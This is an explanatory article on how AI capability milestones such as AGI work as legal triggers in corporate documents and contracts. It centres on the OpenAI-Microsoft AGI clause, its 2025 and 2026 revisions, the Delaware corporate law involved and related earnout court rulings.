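# Capability Milestones as Legal Triggers in the Governance of AI Companies

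## What is a capability trigger, and which legal documents can contain one?

From 2019, Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology that covered only systems less capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most paid work better than people. If OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, the licence would not cover the new system. The two companies changed these terms in October 2025 and dropped the link to AGI in April 2026.

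A capability trigger is a provision that changes someone's rights or duties when AI reaches a stated level of capability. It may change who owns a technology, who controls a company, who pays whom or who may release a model. Conditional terms are common in commercial law. For example, a drug company may owe an inventor a payment when a regulator approves the drug. AI triggers are harder to apply because no regulator certifies that a system has reached AGI, and researchers do not agree on what AGI means.

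OpenAI's triggers grew out of a worry about private control of AGI. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general from former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups, collects statements by the company's leaders about this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2020 that a successful AGI developer might capture all the future value in the universe, and that one group of investors should certainly not have that. But OpenAI needed investors because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing. A trigger allowed it to sell rights to its current systems while withholding rights to AGI.

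### The six parts of a trigger

A trigger has six parts, and a dispute can begin at any of them.

- The event is the thing that has to happen. For Microsoft's licence it was OpenAI's own arrival at AGI. For the stop-and-assist commitment in the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, it is a rival project coming close to AGI first.
- The definition is the test for whether the event has happened. In the OpenAI Charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The contract with Microsoft came to use a different test. The software blogger Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a press report that the 2023 agreement set the bar at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.
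- The decider is the person or body that applies the test. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would make the decision. From October 2025 an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI.
- The consequence is the change in rights or duties. Microsoft would have gone without the new technology. A trigger could also release investment money, the question that Amazon's 2026 commitment letter to OpenAI raises, or change who elects a company's directors, a power that the AI developer Anthropic shares with a trust.
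- The power to amend belongs to whoever can rewrite or delete the trigger before it operates.
- The power to enforce belongs to whoever can go to court if the company ignores the trigger. Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim standing.

When the definition is loose, whoever decides whether it has been met holds most of the power. Six directors applying the OpenAI Charter's wording could have defended either a finding of AGI or a refusal to make one on much the same evidence. A profit figure narrows that discretion but does not remove it, because the reported test concerned the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned.

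Whoever can amend a document can remove any capability trigger it contains. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced, without mentioning AGI, that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the news site The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone, six months after the requirement of an expert panel was introduced.

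### The documents that can contain a trigger

How binding a trigger is depends largely on the document that contains it. Statutes override certificates of incorporation, and certificates override bylaws. The order is less strict below the bylaws. Operating agreements, commercial contracts and agreements with an attorney general bind their parties, while a published policy may not bind anyone.

OpenAI's nonprofit and its present for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so the most important statute for them is Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which only the legislature can change. It contains no AI milestone, but § 102(d) allows a company to write one into its certificate of incorporation. Nearly any provision of the certificate may depend on "facts ascertainable outside such instrument", as long as the certificate sets out clearly and explicitly how those facts operate. Facts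 include any event and "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation", so a finding of AGI by a panel of experts, or by the company's own board, ought to qualify. Provisions that cannot depend on outside facts include the company's name, its duration and the number of shares it may issue. Anyone with standing can sue to interpret or enforce the statute in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company disputes.

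The certificate of incorporation is the founding document that a corporation files with the state. A trigger in the certificate binds people who never negotiated it, including investors who buy shares years later. Under § 141 of the Delaware Code, a certificate can give one class of stock the right to elect directors, and can also give the board's powers to someone else. OpenAI's nonprofit already appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, through a special class of shares called Class N stock. Combined with § 102(d), a class of stock like this would let a company shift control of its board on the day a named body finds that a milestone has occurred.

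Under § 242 of the Delaware Code, the directors must adopt a resolution to change a certificate, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must then approve it, together with a separate majority of any class whose rights the change would harm. If a certificate requires a larger vote for some action, removing that requirement takes the same larger vote. In a nonprofit corporation without stock, a majority of the governing body can change the certificate, unless the certificate also requires a vote of the members. Stockholders usually bring the suits over a for-profit corporation's certificate, while the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit.

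It is somewhat unclear how much a certificate can borrow from other documents. The DealLawyers blog post *What are “Facts Ascertainable” Outside of a Corporate Charter?* (2024) describes *Seavitt v. N-Able*, a 2024 Court of Chancery case about a certificate that made some of its provisions "subject to" a private agreement with stockholders. The defendants relied on § 102(d) to justify this. A certificate that took its definition of AGI from an unpublished investor contract would probably lead to the same dispute.

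Bylaws are a corporation's internal rules on matters such as meetings, elections and committees. They may not conflict with the law or the certificate. The stockholders can always change them, and the certificate may give the directors that power as well. In a corporation without stock, the members hold the power, and there may be very few of them. OpenAI attached its early bylaws to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. Those bylaws made the serving directors the only members and gave them the exclusive right to vote on amendments. The form lists three directors, who could have rewritten any trigger in the bylaws without asking anyone else. Suits over bylaws, like suits over certificates, can go to the Court of Chancery.

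The members of a limited liability company (LLC) govern it through a contract called an operating agreement. They can amend it on whatever terms they have agreed, and ordinarily only the parties can sue to enforce it. This flexibility makes the agreement well suited to unusual promises. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 as a limited partnership, which later became an LLC, it announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (quoted in *Not for Private Gain*).

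A contract with an investor or business partner can contain any trigger the parties accept. Only they can amend it, and usually only they can sue to enforce it. They can also keep it secret. OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish their 2023 agreement, and the $100 billion test became public only in December 2024, when the news outlet The Information reported on documents OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI cited the public's interests as the reason for holding AGI back, but the public had no vote on the clause and no right to enforce it.

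An agreement with an attorney general works differently, because state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) when the company restructured. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. This makes it harder to escape than a commercial contract, which OpenAI could renegotiate with a partner who also wanted to drop a term. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the for-profit company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments that Delaware's attorney general obtained.

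Neither set of commitments contains an AGI trigger. The closest thing is the power of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, to halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This power has a designated decision-maker and a defined consequence, but no fixed event triggers it, so its use depends on the committee's judgement.

A published policy is the weakest of these documents because the company can rewrite or withdraw it, and outsiders generally have no contract to sue under. Examples include the OpenAI Charter and safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers state which capability levels call for which safeguards. A policy can gain some force if a stronger document refers to it. In the California agreement, OpenAI promised that the new for-profit company would publish the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice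 lists a slightly stronger commitment, that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

### Nonprofits, capped-profit companies and public benefit corporations

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act with care and loyalty toward those they serve. Whom they serve and how free they are to honour a trigger that costs investors money both depend on the company's legal form.

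A nonprofit corporation has no owners and cannot distribute its surplus to its directors or other private persons. OpenAI's December 2015 certificate of incorporation describes the company's property as "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. Directors owe their duties to the charitable purpose and to the public it serves, which in OpenAI's case is "all of humanity", and the attorney general can enforce those duties. The purpose can change. OpenAI's original certificate committed it to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology and had no reference to AGI. By April 2020 the company had filed an amended version, under which its purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

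A capped-profit company is legally an ordinary LLC or partnership whose agreement limits how much each investor can earn. At OpenAI, any return above the cap went to the nonprofit. Delaware law lets an LLC's operating agreement change or remove its managers' fiduciary duties, so readers must check the agreement to learn whom the managers serve. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and Altman told Congress in May 2023 that each director had to further the nonprofit's mission, whose principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. He added that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

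A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation with ordinary stockholders and no built-in cap on their returns. Under § 365 of the Delaware Code, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This duty is limited. Directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries as such, and a balancing decision satisfies the law if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

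*Not for Private Gain* objected in April 2025 that this would leave enforcement to people with strong financial reasons to favour returns. That is a fair reading of who can sue, but the lenient test protects directors whether they favour returns or the public benefit. A PBC's board may therefore honour an expensive trigger, even though the statute will seldom compel it to. A certificate can also depart from the default, as OpenAI Group's does by requiring directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

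OpenAI has used all three forms. It incorporated as a nonprofit on 8 December 2015 and raised $130.5 million from donors. In 2019 it added a capped-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. By September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit controlled the capped-profit business, OpenAI Global, LLC, through an intermediate company. OpenAI had proposed ending the nonprofit's control but dropped that part of the plan in 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 28 October 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

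OpenAI's triggers, together with two safety powers that work in a similar way, stand as follows.

| Provision | Event | Decider | Consequence | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, original terms | OpenAI attains AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The new system falls outside Microsoft's licences | Replaced in October 2025 |
| AGI clause, October 2025 terms | OpenAI declares AGI | Independent expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights end, as do its rights to confidential research methods (which would run no later than 2030) | Gone since April 2026; Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 |
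| Reservation of AGI for the nonprofit | OpenAI builds AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The nonprofit governs the technology | Absent from the October 2025 commitments to the attorneys general |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI | No named decider, so in practice OpenAI | OpenAI stops competing with the project and starts assisting it | In the OpenAI Charter, a published policy |
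| Safety and Security Committee's power over releases | No fixed event; the committee judges that a model needs safety measures | The committee | Safety measures, up to a halt to the release | Confirmed in the October 2025 commitments |
| Thresholds in safety frameworks | A model reaches a stated capability level | The developer | Stronger safeguards | Company policy, which the developer can revise |

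## How did the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft work, and why was it removed?

The AGI clause began as a limit on what Microsoft was buying. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in the company's announcement that building a product to cover its computing costs "would mean changing our focus", so it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft (2019) omitted the pre-AGI limit from its own list of terms, which described it as the preferred partner for "commercializing new AI technologies".

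In 2019 OpenAI had a second way to hold technology back. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse a licence that went against its mission. That freedom seems to have shrunk as the partnership grew. By October 2025 Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and products, so the exclusion of AGI mattered much more than it had at the start.

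### The 2019 definition and the board's decision

The two companies kept their 2019 contract private for nearly seven years, until it became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the future of OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI in almost the same words as the OpenAI Charter.

The one difference is that the Charter refers to "systems" and the contract to "a highly autonomous system". On a strict reading, the contract required a single system that beats people at most valuable work, so a set of specialised products would not have been enough. Brockman's 2019 post describes AGI differently, as a system that can master a field at the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A system could meet that description but fail the contract's test if, for example,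 it knew more medicine, law and physics than anyone alive but could not do nursing or building work.

OpenAI wrote on its website that its nonprofit board "determines when we've attained AGI," a passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. AGI was excluded from Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and from the "other commercial terms" between the companies.

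On this wording, Microsoft would have lost rights only to the AGI system and kept its rights to older models. Willison describes the clause more broadly, as making Microsoft's commercial rights "null and void". The narrower reading would still have hurt Microsoft badly, because customers would probably have moved to the new system, but Microsoft could have kept selling the older models.

Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat in November 2023 that it was "unusual" for a board to decide something so operational. He saw no legal obstacle, but he foresaw a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission. Nonprofits such as the Hershey Trust own their businesses outright, so no outside shareholder can object when the mission costs money, whereas OpenAI had Microsoft as an outside investor. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises technology companies, pointed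 out that a majority of the nonprofit's directors were meant to be independent and hold no equity. However, three of the six directors at the time, Brockman, Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI and would have been judging their own company's technology.

### The $100 billion test

According to The Information's account of the 2023 agreement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate $100 billion in profit, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The figure was so large because OpenAI had capped these investors' returns at 100 times their investment, which on $1 billion is $100 billion.

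The 2019 wording would have let OpenAI withhold a system from its investors because of its capabilities, but the profit test let it do so only once its systems could earn everything the investors could ever claim. In 2023 the finance columnist Matt Levine had joked that OpenAI's board would one day hand the investors a cheque for their capped return and carry on without them. The reported test comes close to making that a condition of the contract.

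The profit test has little to do with general intelligence. A narrow system that was very good at selling advertisements might pass it, and a far more capable system might fail because OpenAI chose to give it away. The test also depends on a forecast, since systems making $10 billion a year in profit would need ten years to reach the $100 billion total. The reported wording doesn't say how long they have to reach it.

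The press accounts also disagree about whether the profit test replaced the 2019 definition. The Information reported that OpenAI would reach AGI "only" when it met the profit test. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI could "also" declare that it had met the profit test, which it called "sufficient AGI". If Futurism's version is right, the board could still have declared AGI under the older, vaguer definition, and the $100 billion threshold protected Microsoft much less than it appeared to.

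### Why Microsoft wanted the clause changed

Futurism, citing the Journal's sources, reports that some Microsoft executives never wanted the clause and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft agreed to it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI. Even if the clause was unenforceable, it could have been expensive for Microsoft. If OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft could have sued, and the case might have taken years, during which Microsoft and its customers would not have known whether it had the right to sell OpenAI's newest models.

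By 2025 this had become a practical worry. OODA Loop, a technology news site that also relayed the Journal's reporting, said that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Futurism adds that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 definition, since programming is only one kind of valuable work. But OpenAI's board would have made the decision, and Microsoft's remedy would have been to sue.

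Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared a premature declaration of AGI and that others saw the clause as possible leverage for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights. Even if AGI was not near, the leverage depended on how likely Microsoft thought a declaration was to survive in court and how much Microsoft would lose if it did.

Microsoft had leverage too, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the change by the end of 2025. This deadline put OpenAI under more pressure than Microsoft to reach an agreement.

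### The October 2025 terms

The companies announced their new agreement on 28 October 2025, the day of the restructuring. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published the same list of terms, but not the contract itself. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $135 billion. It kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and products until AGI, along with the exclusive right to host the application programming interface (API) that software developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

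The best-known change was the "independent expert panel", which could only verify a declaration made by OpenAI. The company was unlikely to hold off declaring for long, because nearly all the consequences of a verified declaration favoured OpenAI. The panel therefore mainly protected Microsoft. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how long they would have or which definition they would apply, all of which would have affected how far a court deferred to the panel's finding.

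The October 2025 agreement changed Microsoft's rights to models and products more than it changed the decision process. Those rights would now run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The original 2019 clause was meant to put AGI beyond Microsoft's reach, but under the new terms Microsoft would have kept access for years and lost only its exclusivity. The companies did not explain who would decide which guardrails were appropriate.

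Research rights were the only rights Microsoft could still lose because of AGI. They covered the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models, and they would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The companies excluded model architectures, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the code that runs and adjusts the models, among other things, and Microsoft kept its rights to these. After a verified declaration, it could therefore have kept running OpenAI's released models, but it would have lost access to the methods for building their successors.

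The research category included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. Under that wording, OpenAI could still have kept an AGI system from Microsoft by not releasing it and then obtaining the panel's verification, but it could not have sold the system to anyone else.

The revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period. The panel's finding would therefore affect how much OpenAI owed Microsoft. The arrangement had no fixed end date, so the payments would continue if OpenAI never reached AGI or the panel never agreed that it had.

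Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which suggests that the earlier contract had restricted it. However, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds". The companies described these as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The thresholds appear to have been a cap that stopped Microsoft from using OpenAI's own technology to overtake it, but one high enough to leave Microsoft plenty of room. They applied until OpenAI declared AGI, whereas the research rights and revenue share depended on the panel's verification.

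Under the agreement, OpenAI could also now release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish the criteria, so it is unclear whether they set a minimum level of capability, a maximum or both.

In return for its concessions, OpenAI gained several other freedoms. It could develop some products with other companies and serve US national security customers through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's rights did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

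### The Amazon dispute and the April 2026 amendment

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 but kept its exclusive rights over the API. Those rights became a problem when OpenAI made a deal with Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Azure.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that nothing in their relationship had changed, including the definition of AGI, which they still did not disclose. They also said that they had always contemplated collaborations like the one with Amazon, and that Microsoft would receive a share of the revenue from them.

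Under the statement, Azure remained the only host for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request separately and keep no record of earlier ones. This applied even to requests that came from any collaboration with Amazon. The statement left room for argument over whether Microsoft's exclusive rights covered services that do keep a record, such as an AI agent that remembers the earlier steps of a task.

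Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the deal but took no legal action. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's plan to offer AI products on Amazon's cloud led directly to new negotiations between OpenAI and Microsoft, because Microsoft was concerned that the plan might violate the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes personally over several weeks.

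The companies announced the result on 27 April 2026. OpenAI could now serve all its products through any cloud provider, although new products would come to Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap and regardless of how far OpenAI's technology advanced. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, which had been 20%, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the central exchange as Microsoft giving up its exclusivity and keeping the money it had been paying OpenAI.

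OpenAI and Microsoft cited flexibility and certainty, but the terms suggest a more specific reason for removing the AGI clause. Under the October agreement, AGI served mainly as an end date for Microsoft's exclusivity, research rights and revenue share. The April amendment ended the exclusivity immediately and gave the revenue share a fixed end date. That left the research rights, which would have expired after 2030 anyway. An AGI clause would have had little remaining effect, and keeping it would have meant keeping the panel and the risk of a dispute. The companies did not mention research rights or compute thresholds in April, so it is unclear what became of either.

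### What a declaration would have saved OpenAI

As an illustration with invented revenue, suppose that OpenAI earns $50 billion every year, all of it subject to the revenue share, and declares AGI on 1 January 2028. At the 20% rate reported in *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year. With no AGI clause and no cap, it would pay $30 billion from the declaration until the end of 2030. The table applies the 20% rate to every version of the agreement, although the rate may have differed in the early years.

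| Version | What OpenAI needs | Saving, 2028–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Original terms, all revenue comes from the AGI system | A decision by the nonprofit board | $30 billion |
| Original terms, half of revenue comes from the AGI system | A decision by the nonprofit board | $15 billion |
| 2023 terms as reported, all revenue comes from the AGI system | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | $30 billion, or nothing if the systems fail the test |
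| October 2025 terms, panel takes six months | A declaration that the panel verifies | $25 billion, or nothing if the panel refuses |
| April 2026 terms | No declaration has any effect | Nothing |

The second row follows from the narrow reading of the original clause, under which only the AGI system fell outside the commercial terms and payments on older products would have continued. In the example in the October 2025 row, each month of the expert panel's deliberation would have cost OpenAI about $830 million. That would have given OpenAI a strong reason to hurry the panel and Microsoft a strong reason to prolong its review by sending more evidence.

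The example leaves out the payments that Microsoft used to make to OpenAI. If Microsoft sold $10 billion of OpenAI's models a year, it owed OpenAI $2 billion. A declaration that stopped those sales would also have ended that payment, reducing OpenAI's net saving from $10 billion a year to $8 billion, unless the customers bought from OpenAI directly.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of what the threat was worth in negotiations. Let *p* be the chance that a declaration would survive a legal challenge, *L* Microsoft's loss if it did, and *C* the cost to Microsoft of fighting it. Microsoft should have been willing to give up as much as *pL* + *C* to remove the clause. If it saw a one in five chance of losing $30 billion, that is $6 billion plus costs, even though it expected to win. This estimate counts only the revenue share. The true figure would have been higher, because under the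 original terms Microsoft would also have lost the right to sell the new system.

Microsoft's shareholding made the payments somewhat less important to it, because a shareholder with 27% of OpenAI gains about 27 cents from each dollar that OpenAI keeps instead of paying to Microsoft. Microsoft was therefore better placed to accept a cap on the payments after October 2025 than when its returns had a fixed limit. For OpenAI, the April terms replaced a large but uncertain saving with a smaller, more reliable one. Under the October terms, it would have owed $10 billion a year indefinitely if the panel never verified AGI. Under the April terms, it stops paying after 2030 whatever happens, and may pay less before then if it reaches the cap.

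### Did removing the clause cost the public a safeguard?

The best argument for removing the clause is that nobody could have applied it reliably. OpenAI itself did not treat AGI as a clear event, writing in a February 2023 post quoted by VentureBeat that "the first AGI will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If a contract moves billions of dollars at one point on a continuum, the parties will fight over where that point is. The clause also made planning harder for Microsoft, which was building data centres for a partner whose board could have voted to end part of their agreement.

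The clause also gave both companies a reason to be dishonest about AGI, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it early and Microsoft from denying it for as long as possible. Outsiders would have had good reason to distrust what either company said about it. The reported idea of declaring AGI over a coding agent shows how this incentive could have worked in practice. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, raised a different objection in 2023, saying that arguing over who should decide lent legitimacy to the claim that AGI was possible at all.

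Supporters of the amendment can also argue that it achieved part of the clause's aim sooner. If the clause was meant to prevent one company from having exclusive control of OpenAI's most powerful technology, the amendment did that by ending Microsoft's exclusivity in April 2026, without anyone having to prove that AGI had arrived.

The case against removing the clause starts with Microsoft's original agreement, as OpenAI described it on its website, to "leave AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". Large investors rarely agree in advance to have no right to the most valuable thing their money might produce. Under the April terms, Microsoft has a licence to any AGI that OpenAI builds before 2033 and releases as a product. No term that the companies have announced requires independent experts to examine a claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

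The clause gave the public only limited protection. It kept AGI from Microsoft but did not stop OpenAI from selling AGI to everyone else. It also took effect only if the board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, and a board that wanted to keep Microsoft's money could have delayed that decision.

Most of the safeguard was gone before April 2026, because in October 2025 the companies had extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI. Until then, if OpenAI's board considered a new system too dangerous to hand to a commercial partner, it could have kept the system from Microsoft by declaring it to be AGI. Afterwards, the nearest equivalent was the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. The companies' announcements do not make clear whether a halt would also stop Microsoft from using a model it already holds under its licence.

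## How would a court decide whether a capability milestone had been reached?

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause before either asked a court to apply it. The closest cases that courts have decided come from the drug and medical device industries, where a company that buys a smaller one often pays part of the price only if the smaller company's product later passes a stated test. Lawyers call these payments earnouts, and since 2024 Delaware courts have decided three disputes over them worth more than $100 million each.

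### From plain meaning to outside evidence

A Delaware court begins with the plain meaning of the words, as a reasonable outsider would understand them. The judge reads the agreement as a whole and tries to give every word some effect. If only one reading is reasonable, the judge applies it and disregards emails, drafts and testimony about what the parties wanted. If two readings are reasonable, the wording is ambiguous, and the judge can use that evidence to choose between them.

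In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Zurn, 2024), Judge Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery took both routes in one judgment. Alexion, a drug company, had agreed in 2018 to pay up to $1.2 billion for Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody drug for autoimmune diseases. It paid $400 million upfront and promised the rest in instalments for eight milestones. The first milestone, worth $130 million, was a successful Phase 1 trial (the first stage of testing in people) of a version of the drug injected under the skin. The contract defined success by five criteria. Alexion conceded three and disputed the other two through a seven-day trial.

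One disputed criterion required data that "supports weekly or less frequent subcutaneous administration in long term safety and efficacy studies". Syntimmune's former stockholders read this as a test of how often patients would need the drug. Alexion read it as also requiring the drug to be ready for a long-term study, and said it was not ready because it was building up in volunteers' bodies for unexplained reasons. Zurn found both readings reasonable and turned to the negotiations. Alexion had tried several times to make readiness for the next phase part of the milestone, and Syntimmune had refused. When a colleague circulated the final wording of the criterion, Alexion's lead negotiator replied that they still needed to add a readiness requirement. Zurn inferred that the negotiator did not believe the wording already contained one, and gave that email far more weight than the negotiator's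 trial testimony.

The other criterion required that the antibodies a patient's body forms against the drug have no meaningful impact on how the drug moved through the body or on how well it worked, "as evidenced by total IgG reduction". IgG is the blood protein that the drug was meant to lower. Alexion wanted the court to consider other measures as well, and experts on both sides agreed that scientists do not use IgG to measure how a drug moves through the body. Zurn found the wording unambiguous and enforced it anyway, because the parties had chosen IgG as their only measure. An earlier draft had "including" instead of "as evidenced by", which would have made IgG one measure among several.

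A court will enforce a crude test for a milestone if the contract clearly adopts one. A judge would probably have found the reported $100 billion profit test easier to apply than the 2019 definition of AGI, because "economically valuable work" in that definition could mean all paid work or only work that a computer can do.

Under Delaware law, if a judge found the 2019 wording ambiguous, statements from the time of signing would matter most. Greg Brockman's 2019 post, which Microsoft could read, described AGI as mastery of many fields. That helps OpenAI, because one side's understanding counts for much more if the other side knew of it or had reason to. Statements about AGI by either company's executives in 2025 or 2026 would carry less weight. California judges provisionally consider evidence from outside the contract before they decide whether its words are ambiguous, so drafts and emails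 can be considered earlier there.

Vagueness is a separate problem from ambiguity, where a term has two or more distinct meanings and the court picks one. A vague term, such as "highly autonomous", has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. The drafts may not help, because the parties may never have agreed where those boundaries were. Courts rarely refuse to enforce a contract because of vagueness, and do so only if its terms give them no basis for telling whether someone has broken it or what remedy to give.

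In a borderline case, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Syntimmune's former stockholders had to show that their reading was right and that the trial data satisfied it. If OpenAI had declared AGI and withheld a new model, Microsoft would have been the plaintiff and would probably have had to prove that the model was not AGI. Even specialists struggle to avoid vague terms. As the deal took shape, a Syntimmune employee called the milestones "quite vague", and others later wrote that the draft "looks like a lawyer trying to define something that he does not understand".

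### When one party decides

A court reviewing a decision by OpenAI's nonprofit board under the original AGI clause would normally have asked whether the board had used its power in good faith, rather than deciding for itself whether AGI had been reached.

This limit comes from the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise that Delaware law reads into every contract. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court said that if a contract gives one side discretion over something central to the deal, and that side uses it to defeat the deal's overall purpose, a court can require it to act reasonably and in good faith.

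If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2025 because of a coding agent, as its executives reportedly discussed, Microsoft would have argued that the board was using the clause to escape OpenAI's payments, and asked for the board's minutes and any internal estimates of the savings. OpenAI would have answered that Microsoft had knowingly let the board decide. The outcome would probably have depended on whether the directors had honestly considered the definition, which would have been much easier for OpenAI to defend than a claim that the system really was AGI.

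The implied covenant protects only the parties to the contract, so it would not have helped the public if the board had refused to declare AGI in order to keep Microsoft's money.

The covenant is also a poor tool for fixing a milestone that later events have made obsolete. In 2019, Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion more tied to ten milestones, according to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Makes Earnouts Less Risky For Buyers* (2026). The agreement tied the regulatory milestones to 510(k) clearance, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then closed that route for the first surgical use of Auris's new robot and required a more demanding review, called "de novo". Arnold & Porter's *Lessons From Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis* (2026)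 notes that none of the milestones was achieved after the change.

Fortis Advisors sued for Auris's former stockholders. In September 2024 the Court of Chancery held, among other things, that the implied covenant obliged Johnson & Johnson to pursue the first milestone by the new route. It awarded more than $1 billion, including $300 million for that milestone, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the implied-covenant ruling on 12 January 2026. The FDA was already signalling a change of policy when the parties signed, and the agreement put the risk of regulatory developments on the sellers. Justice LeGrow limited the covenant to developments the parties could not have anticipated, not ones they simply failed to consider.

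A court is unlikely to fix a badly written AI trigger if the parties could have foreseen the problem. In 2019 both OpenAI and Microsoft could have foreseen a dispute over what counts as AGI, so neither could easily have asked a judge to supply a better test. The same applies if a contract names a benchmark and the publisher later withdraws it.

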